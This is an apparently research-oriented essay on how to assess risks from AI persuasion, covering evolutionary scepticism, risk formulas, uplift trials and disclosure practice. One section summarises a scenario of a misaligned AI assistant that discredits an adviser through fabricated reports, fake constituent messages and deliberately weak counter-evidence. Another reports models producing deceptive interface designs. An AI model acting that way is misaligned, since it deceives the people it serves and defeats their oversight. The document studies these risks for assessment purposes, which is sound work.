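Sceptics have good reasons to doubt some people's expectation that a future AI will be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, takes the threat seriously but also gives an evolutionary argument against it. Our ancestors constantly tried to manipulate one another, and those who were easily manipulated would have been at a disadvantage. Humans should therefore have few weaknesses that an untrusted stranger can exploit in a short interaction.

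The historical record supports the sceptics. According to the essay, only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. If a short message could reliably convert people, campaigns would probably have found it and more people would have switched. The essay also cites studies in which propaganda changed vote shares by only one or two percentage points, although most of those studies involved little exposure to it.

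Greater intelligence may also improve persuasion only up to a low limit. People react unpredictably, the same words work differently in different settings, and people who notice hostile pressure tend to resist it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

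The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues do not refute that prediction. AI clearly beat the experts, and none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments outperformed the AI's average. But agreeing with a policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus requires little sacrifice, and most of the effect on attitudes faded within months.

This is a strong case for leaving hypnotic phrases and hidden triggers out of an assessment, at least until someone demonstrates one. It applies much less to defaults, rankings and payments, which work without overcoming anyone's resistance. The evolutionary argument is also about how people respond to strangers, and they may be less guarded with an assistant that has given them good advice for a year.

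### The case that powerful systems would combine methods

An AI system that can use several methods of persuasion may not need exceptional skill at any one of them. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that campaigners get very little time with each person, whereas friends and partners get a great deal and probably have far more influence. An AI companion or assistant could also spend a great deal of time with each person. It would only need people to keep returning and to trust it more than other sources, so it would not have to change anyone's mind permanently in one conversation.

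The essay gives a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. It gives 15% for an AI that could win people's trust even after a warning that it might lie. It calls these numbers "very made-up" and rates the threat as perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from misaligned AI seeking power.

A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes how several channels of persuasion might work together. Its main example is a politician whose AI assistant tries to discredit a loyal adviser. The politician hears the accusation from the assistant, from staff who use the same AI, from a fabricated report, and from messages that seem to come from constituents. These sources look independent, but the same AI system is behind all of them. When the politician asks for evidence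 in the adviser's favor, the assistant supplies the weakest it can find.

Such a plan would require officials to rely heavily on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly in areas where safety is critical. The 2026 essay points instead to a January announcement by the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The announcement shows that AI is gaining access to a cautious institution, but not that officials let it shape their decisions.

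The essay also argues that stubbornness or rival AIs probably wouldn't protect people. An assistant that is usually right gives its users a strong incentive to believe it, and officials who distrust it may fall behind those who trust it. A rival AI might expose a lie by the assistant, but only if it had a motive and could see what was happening. Even then, the user might conclude that AIs often disagree and carry on as before.

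These conclusions depend on the essay's pessimistic assumptions that an AI outperforms people at all remote work, wants to deceive them and faces few safeguards. The essay's claim is also limited to persuading people of things that are surprising but believable, which excludes 1 + 1 = 3. Sceptics can add that human advisers have always had their own agendas and that democracies have coped. However, a human adviser seldom controls the briefings, the inbox and the search for counter-evidence all at once, as such an AI could.

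There is little direct evidence on combined methods. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that dark patterns were more effective when they added more obstacles. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested a mixture of dialogue and social pressure on 480 people in Japan, who tended to follow an AI agent that another agent had apparently persuaded.

The combined effect of two methods may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a default changes the choices of 15 people in 100 and fake reviews change the choices of 10. Together they might change 25, or just 15 if the reviews work only on people the default would have influenced anyway. They could also change more than 25 if the reviews stop people from questioning the default.

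Even a modest advantage in persuasion might be enough for someone who already has power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that whoever controls the companies behind widely used AI systems could gain enormous leverage, though it acknowledges the evolutionary argument. One reader of *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, the Manifold writer's account of his experiment, argued that bribery and blackmail alone would eventually make AI vastly superhuman at persuasion. The eight experts whom Levy and colleagues surveyed disagreed widely about how effective AI persuasion would be.

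### Testing every method or justifying every exclusion

The table shows the most damaging objection to including each method and how far it succeeds on current evidence.

| Method | Most damaging objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal and passing cues | Little or no effect in the best tests | Defeats the argument for now |
| Stimuli fitted to the brain | No demonstrated effect on an important decision | Defeats the argument for now |
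| Reminders and social comparisons | Small effects that humans can already produce | Defeats it except at very large scale |
| Defaults and dark patterns | Existing law and low uplift | Limits it to systems that design or adapt interfaces |
| Rankings and feeds | Access comes from the deployer | Limits it to companies that control what people see |
| Fake accounts | Small audiences and opposing campaigns | Limits it to systems that can run accounts and reach real communities |
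| One-way messages | Chat tests are a rough guide to written ones | Limits it mainly to synthetic voices, video and impersonation |
| Writing suggestions | Evidence only of short-term effects | Limits it to widely used assistants |
| Payments and threats | Existing law and the need for money or secrets | Limits it to agents that can obtain either |

At most, the argument shows that developers must justify each method they leave out of a risk assessment. They can't reasonably be required to test every method, because that would take thousands of studies, many of them on methods that probably don't work.

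The weaker conclusion is that a risk assessment should either cover a method or give a reason for excluding it. A sound objection to covering a particular method is such a reason, so it does not refute this conclusion. For example, a developer could leave out subliminal cues because the best tests found no effect, or bribery because its system has no access to money. Defining persuasion as dialogue is not an adequate reason, because the definition does not show that other methods are ineffective or that someone else is checking them.

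Levy and colleagues explicitly exclude incentives because these change a person's real situation, not their beliefs about it. They admit that blackmail is a borderline case, since the wording of a threat can also affect beliefs. That distinction justifies leaving incentives out of one study, but a company that copied the exclusion would still have to assess incentives elsewhere or explain why its systems could not use them.

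There is a real risk that the weak conclusion will produce only paperwork, with a stock phrase such as "covered by existing law" beside every method. But a written reason at least gives outsiders something to check, and makes it easier to notice when the reason no longer applies, for instance because an agent that had no money has since received a budget. AISI has adopted a similar rule, and now requires its testers to justify giving agents internet access.

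A developer that gives a separate reason for excluding each method can still miss the risk of combining them. It might exclude fake accounts because few people see their posts, and rankings because its model does not control a feed. If a customer then connects the model to a feed, the model could promote the fake accounts' posts, and neither reason would apply.

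## How an assessment can account for these methods

A developer can give a sound reason for leaving a method out of an assessment only if it knows what its system can do outside a chat window. An assessment should therefore first establish what the system has access to, then consider what harm that access could lead to. The steps below use an invented example in which a city council plans to have an AI assistant write briefings and draft decisions for 40 planning officials.

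### The steps

1. List the system's access. The assistant can read planning files, search the web and write to officials. It has no money and cannot contact the public.
2. Match the access to methods. Writing briefings allows selective information, and drafting decisions allows defaults.
3. Name the people exposed. The officials read the briefings, and residents live with the results without seeing them.
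4. Estimate the number of attempts. This depends on how many decisions the officials make and how often the assistant would slant a briefing.
5. Estimate efficacy, meaning how many more decisions go the assistant's way after a slanted briefing than after a balanced one.
6. Estimate the consequences of a changed decision, such as homes built on a flood plain.
7. Subtract what existing tools already allow. Human staff also write slanted briefings, so only the additional harm counts as uplift.
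8. Record each exclusion, the reason for it, and the change that would make the reason invalid.

Steps 4 and 5 need separate evidence, which is why Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy separately. The record from step 8 could be as short as this:

| Method | Decision | Reason | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective briefings | Assess | The assistant chooses what officials read | Not applicable |
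| Draft decisions | Assess | Officials may sign the draft as it stands | Not applicable |
| Payments | Exclude | The assistant has no funds | It gets a budget |
| Fake accounts | Exclude | It cannot post or write to the public | It gets a public email address |
| Subliminal cues | Exclude | The best tests found no effect | Independent teams find one |

### The risk formula

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying three quantities. Adapted to persuasion, the formula is:

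risk = frequency of opportunities × probability of harm per opportunity × impact

- The frequency of opportunities is how often, in a period such as a year, a sequence of events begins that could end in harm. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split it into the number of people who might try and the number of attempts each would make.
- The probability of harm per opportunity is the chance that the whole sequence then happens. The system has to attempt the influence, the person has to notice the material and act on it, and nobody can correct the mistake in time.
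- Impact is the size of the harm if the sequence is completed, in a stated unit such as pounds or injuries.

To estimate the expected harm per period, an assessor first has to define what counts as an opportunity for harm, because the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on the definition. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm can be unlikely in any one interaction but likely at some point in a year. If each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm and there are 10 million interactions, the expected number of harms is 10, and at least one is almost certain.

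Good data seldom exist for every term, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss and revise their answers, and a computer then draws repeatedly from the resulting ranges to produce a range for the total risk. To check that experts were paying attention, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with plenty of historical data.

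The method has been thoroughly tested only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues expect it to suit harmful manipulation too, because manipulation usually has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They make no such claim for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects. Fraud with a cloned voice, for example, fits the method well. A feed that slowly changes what a country argues about has no attacker and no clear final step, so any estimate of its risk would depend mostly on assumptions.

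### Two invented examples

Suppose a news app shows 10 million people slanted summaries before a referendum, and this moves 0.3% of them, on balance, from No to Yes:

10,000,000 × 0.003 = 30,000 changed votes

In the council, 40 officials make five decisions each, and slanted briefings raise the share that go the assistant's way by 10 percentage points:

40 × 5 × 0.10 = 20 changed decisions

Both totals are probably too high if the effects come from ordinary published studies. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (April 2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive findings. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, or 40% of the original size. Some decline was inevitable because they selected only positive findings. An assessor without better information could still multiply a published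 effect by 0.4 as a rough correction. This would reduce the effect too much for a large preregistered trial and possibly too little for a nudge, since the gap between academic and government nudge trials was even wider.

The table applies this correction and then three more, all with invented values.

| Adjustment | Referendum votes | Officials' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 30,000 | 20 |
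| Keep 40% to correct for inflated effects | 12,000 | 8 |
| Fading before the decision | 6,000 (half remains on polling day) | 8 (officials decide the same day) |
| Opposing messages | 3,000 (rival campaigns cancel half) | 8 (officials see no rival briefing) |
| Subtract what existing tools would achieve | 1,000 (human editors would have changed 2,000) | 5 (human staff would have changed 3) |

The corrections reduce the referendum figure by a factor of 30 and the council figure by a factor of 4. One reason the second reduction is smaller is that fading matters only until someone acts, and the officials act the same day. The assessor also has to apply the same corrections to existing tools as to the AI system. Otherwise, the assessor will subtract an inflated figure from a realistic one.

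Even after these corrections, 1,000 is not necessarily worse than 5, because a headcount leaves out how close the vote is and how much harm each decision could do. Each person who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, so 1,000 switches move it by 2,000. That would reverse a national decision if No led by 1,500 votes, but not if it led by 400,000. Suppose every result between a 500,000-vote win for No and a 500,000-vote win for Yes is equally likely. The chance that the app changes the outcome is then 0.2%, and the impact term is the harm of the wrong outcome rather than 1,000 small harms. The five planning decisions might do little harm if they concern garden sheds, but much more if one of them puts 300 homes on a flood plain.

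An average can also hide how the harm is distributed. The council's starting estimate of 20 changed decisions could mean that each of the 200 decisions has a separate one-in-ten chance of changing, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of all 200 changing together because every official relies on the same assistant. The second possibility is much more dangerous, since colleagues who would normally catch one another's mistakes would all have read the same slanted material. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total harm when rare events cause most of it, and recommend modelling such events separately.

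### Measuring uplift

The subtraction in the last row of the table needs evidence about what people could do without the AI system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Testing the system alone shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on what the model produces. The main measure is a ratio:

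uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing. If people cannot do the task without help, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has made something newly possible.

Their review lists only nine published uplift tests, all on biological, chemical or cyber threats and none on persuasion. Several had ten or fewer people or teams per condition, and the reported ratios ranged from 0.94 to 2.5.

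The design needs adapting for persuasion because it measures how well the user performs, and persuasion affects someone else. One solution is a two-stage trial. Designers with AI, designers without it, and the AI alone would each build a sign-up page from the same ordinary business brief. Other participants would then each see one of the pages at random, and the researchers would count how many bought something they had said they did not want.

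The ratio can also mislead. If AI raises one method's effect from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, the ratio is 5. If it raises another's from 10 to 20 points, the ratio is 2, but the added effect is 25 times as large. A per-attempt ratio also leaves out the number of attempts. In the earlier fraud example, AI made each attempt half as likely to succeed, a ratio of 0.5, yet the number of victims rose from 10 to 500. An assessor should estimate the total yearly harm with and without AI and report the difference beside the ratio.

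### How certain a result should be

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. They also advise against letting strict corrections for multiple tests hide a possible risk.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could mislead a young field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues instead that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, and that designing them for statistical power makes no sense.

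The choice of standard affects how many people a trial needs. In the earlier calculation, a trial needed about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in opinion. A 95% chance requires about 650, and adding the stricter significance level raises that to about 990. The two standards protect against different mistakes, so the right one depends on the purpose. A scientific claim that a method works should meet the stricter significance level. A decision to release a system should also consider effects that the trial could not rule out.

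For negative results, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible effects all lie within limits set in advance. Suppose a trial estimates an effect of 0.5 points, with a plausible range from −2 to 3. The effect is not statistically significant, but if anything above 1 point would be dangerous, the trial has not shown that the method is safe.

Their example of a worrying effect, a ratio of 5 or more, is too high for most persuasion methods. A voice-cloning tool that doubled fraud losses would fall below that threshold. It makes more sense to set the limit by working backwards from the harm. If the news app should change no more than 5,000 votes among 10 million people, the limit is 0.05 percentage points. Detecting an effect that small would take about 16 million people per group, more than the app has users. No trial could show that the app stays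 within that limit, so the developer would have to rely on safeguards, such as showing both sides' arguments. Detecting a 10-point effect on the officials would take only about 400 people per group, but that is still ten times the number of officials, so the researchers would have to recruit stand-ins.

### Comparing sources of evidence

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness | Ethical limit |
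|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Whether a method changes beliefs or behaviour | Small stakes and short exposure | Consent, and no serious or lasting harm |
| Platform holdout groups | Effects on real users over months | The company controls access and data | Users may not know they are in an experiment |
| Audits of generated interfaces | How often a system produces a deceptive design | No measure of the effect on people | Few, unless auditors submit false requests to real services |
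| Simulated users | Which designs deserve a human trial | Models may not react as people do | The simulation could help someone refine manipulation |
| Incident data | That a harm is possible, and how bad it was | Nobody counts the failed attempts | Victims' privacy |

Randomised trials provide the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but trials with AI have unusual problems. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, with a median of 110 participants per study. One researcher noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update. Others worried that people in the control group would use AI anyway, or that participants would perform differently because they knew they had AI help.

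Some of these problems are easier to avoid in trials of one-way persuasion. A leaflet does not change when the company updates the model that generated it, and readers need not know whether a person or a model wrote it. A feed that adapts to each user has neither advantage. Whatever the method, a negative result covers only what the trial tested. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others.

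The 2026 guidelines offer a template that makes such limits clear, so that readers are less likely to mistake a finding about purchases for one about elections. A claim should state the people, the treatment, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the period. For example, an assessor might write that, among UK adults buying travel insurance, an AI-designed page raised purchases of extra cover by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 7) compared with a human-designed page during a single visit.

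Few trials follow people for long enough to measure how quickly persuasion fades. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) tested 120 people immediately, after a day and after a week. After a week, responses that invoked authority scored 0.61 on their index of persistence, and neutral responses scored 0.32. Because neutral responses contain no manipulation, the index can't be the share of the effect that remained. The study suggests that some influence lasts a week, but it doesn't give assessors a usable rate of fading.

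Ethics limits trials most where the potential harm is greatest. Researchers can use fictitious products, keep losses small and explain everything afterwards, but they can't risk someone's savings. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using safe proxy tasks, after checking that results on a proxy predict those on similar tasks. They suggest that the proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation. That leaves up to 75% unexplained, so a reassuring result on a proxy is weak evidence about the real danger. Researchers also tend to exclude vulnerable people to protect them, which may make a method look weaker than it would be in use.

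A holdout group is a random set of users who keep the old version of a product while everyone else gets the new one. It can measure small effects on real behaviour that a recruited sample would miss. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called gradual product launches an underused opportunity, because companies often release features to some users first anyway. The comparison works only if chance or a technical constraint decides who goes first. If the keenest users get the feature early, the two groups would have differed even without it. Holdouts also become hard to justify once the company suspects harm, because continuing the experiment keeps exposing people to it. An independent ethics review and a rule for stopping early would help.

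Audits need no human subjects. Chen and colleagues asked each model to produce designs and explain them, and some deceptive intentions were visible only in the explanations. The share of deceptive components ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another. Audits can also make a remedy look more effective than the evidence supports. In a smaller set of components, the deceptive share fell from 54.2% to 38.9% when the prompt listed human values, but the differences between the prompts were not statistically significant.

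Chen and colleagues also compared the models' components with an earlier study of shopping sites designed by people. The models used less social pressure than the human designers but more misleading visual emphasis and forced steps. This comparison does not measure uplift, because the instructions differed. The audit also covered components separately, so it may have missed tricks, such as customer endorsements, that appear only on complete pages.

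AI agents could make audits cheaper. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested an agent on the privacy-request forms of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The study examined whether the agent could complete the process, how consistently it identified dark patterns and when its judgement failed. An assessor would need to make the same checks and have people review a sample of the agent's findings.

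Using AI agents as stand-ins for human users is riskier. *SusBench* (2025) tests how susceptible agents are to dark patterns on real websites. This is useful to know because people increasingly let agents shop and fill in forms for them, but an agent ignoring a flashing countdown is weak evidence of how a tired customer would respond. Accurate simulations can also be used to develop manipulation that works on people. The adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues learned to steer simulated players and then steered real ones. Anyone who builds accurate simulated users for a safety test should control access to them as carefully as access to the results.

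Incident reports are most useful for estimating the impact term, because they record the harm successful attempts caused. They are much less useful for estimating probability. Murray and colleagues consider AI incident reports too scarce for robust statistics and not necessarily informative about newer models.

### Combined methods

Methods can combine as steps in a chain or as alternative routes, and the arithmetic differs. Suppose a fraud succeeds only if a clerk prepares a payment, which has a 30% chance, and a manager approves it, which has a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the whole fraud has a 6% chance (0.3 × 0.2). If either of two independent approaches would be enough, with chances of 10% and 20%, at least one succeeds 28% of the time:

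1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28

Independence is often a bad assumption for persuasion. If the same cloned voice convinces both the clerk and the manager, the chance that both comply could be as high as 20%, more than three times the first estimate. Murray and colleagues handle this by adding the shared cause to the model. They don't account for more people attempting a fraud once it becomes more likely to work.

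To test two methods together, researchers can assign people to four groups that get neither method, only the first, only the second, or both. Comparing the groups shows whether the combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Because nobody can test every combination, assessors should start with those the system can easily use given its access. The council's assistant both selects the evidence and drafts the decision, so assessors should test that pair first.

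Assessors need to select scenarios in a similar way. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of cyberattack, then kept those that were plausible, representative of past attacks or likely to benefit from AI. They admit that this favours familiar scenarios. For persuasion, an assessor could correct for this by always including at least one scenario that was impossible before AI, such as one person running a thousand distinct and consistent accounts.

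### Methods with little evidence

When there is no evidence that a method works, the assessor should record whether good studies found no effect or nobody has looked. Independent teams have repeatedly tested passing cues and found no effect. Nobody has studied how slanted writing suggestions affect people over several years.

Estimating an untested method's effect as a range is more honest than assuming it is zero. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* explains that an assessor can use the top of the range to be cautious or the bottom to avoid unnecessary rules. If even an effect at the top would cause little harm, the developer can exclude the method. If an effect at the bottom would cause serious harm, the developer should act without waiting for another study. Research is most valuable between these two cases, where its results would change the decision.

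The top of the range still needs justification. Someone could assign a one-in-a-thousand chance to a phrase that controls anyone who hears it, multiply that by an enormous harm and conclude that no other risk matters. Without some evidence for that probability, the conclusion is unsupported. It is better to record the method as speculative and name the result that would change this, such as an independently reproducible effect on an important decision.

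### Changes in access after release

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are supposed to keep assessing a model after its release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists post-market monitoring among the required analyses, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must repeat the process until they reach an acceptable level of risk. For non-conversational methods, a change in the model's access is an important reason to reassess. New permission to spend money, contact the public, rank content or remember users can invalidate an earlier decision to exclude these methods from the assessment, even if the model itself is unchanged.

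Deployers often make these changes, so the developer may not find out about them. The developer could require customers to report certain permissions, or set limits that only it can lift.

The baseline for comparison also changes over time. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a "boiling frog" problem, in which each comparison uses a slightly more capable baseline and nobody notices the total change. If ten successive models each add 5% to the harm from fraud, each looks acceptable compared with its predecessor, but together they add 63%. Developers should therefore compare a new model with the tools available before generative AI as well as with current ones.

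Repeating a human trial for each update would be slow and expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. This could work once there are enough trials to fit the prediction, but there are too few now.

### Publishing the findings

Assessors have to let outsiders check their work without teaching anyone to manipulate people. Outsiders currently can't check many uplift studies. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were never expected to be made public. One researcher complained that developers' published summaries often omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

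A public report can usually include the type of method, the people tested, the control condition, the size and duration of the effect, and the reasons for each exclusion. It can leave out the exact wording of successful messages, the settings of an adaptive system and the characteristics that made particular people easy to influence. Some findings may need to be published later. If a test shows that a widely used approval process accepts cloned voices, the assessors should tell the organisations that use it before publishing, so that they have time to change it.

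Independent reviewers can examine material that is withheld from the public. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to hold study plans in a secure register and review the methods before researchers collect any data. That would also stop a developer from quietly dropping an unwelcome result. The 2026 guidelines distinguish between disclosing that a step took place, sharing the materials, having an outsider verify them, and having others repeat the analysis or the study. Researchers may not be able to share the materials from a sensitive study openly, but an outsider with access could still verify them. The developer should then say who checked the work and what they were allowed to see.
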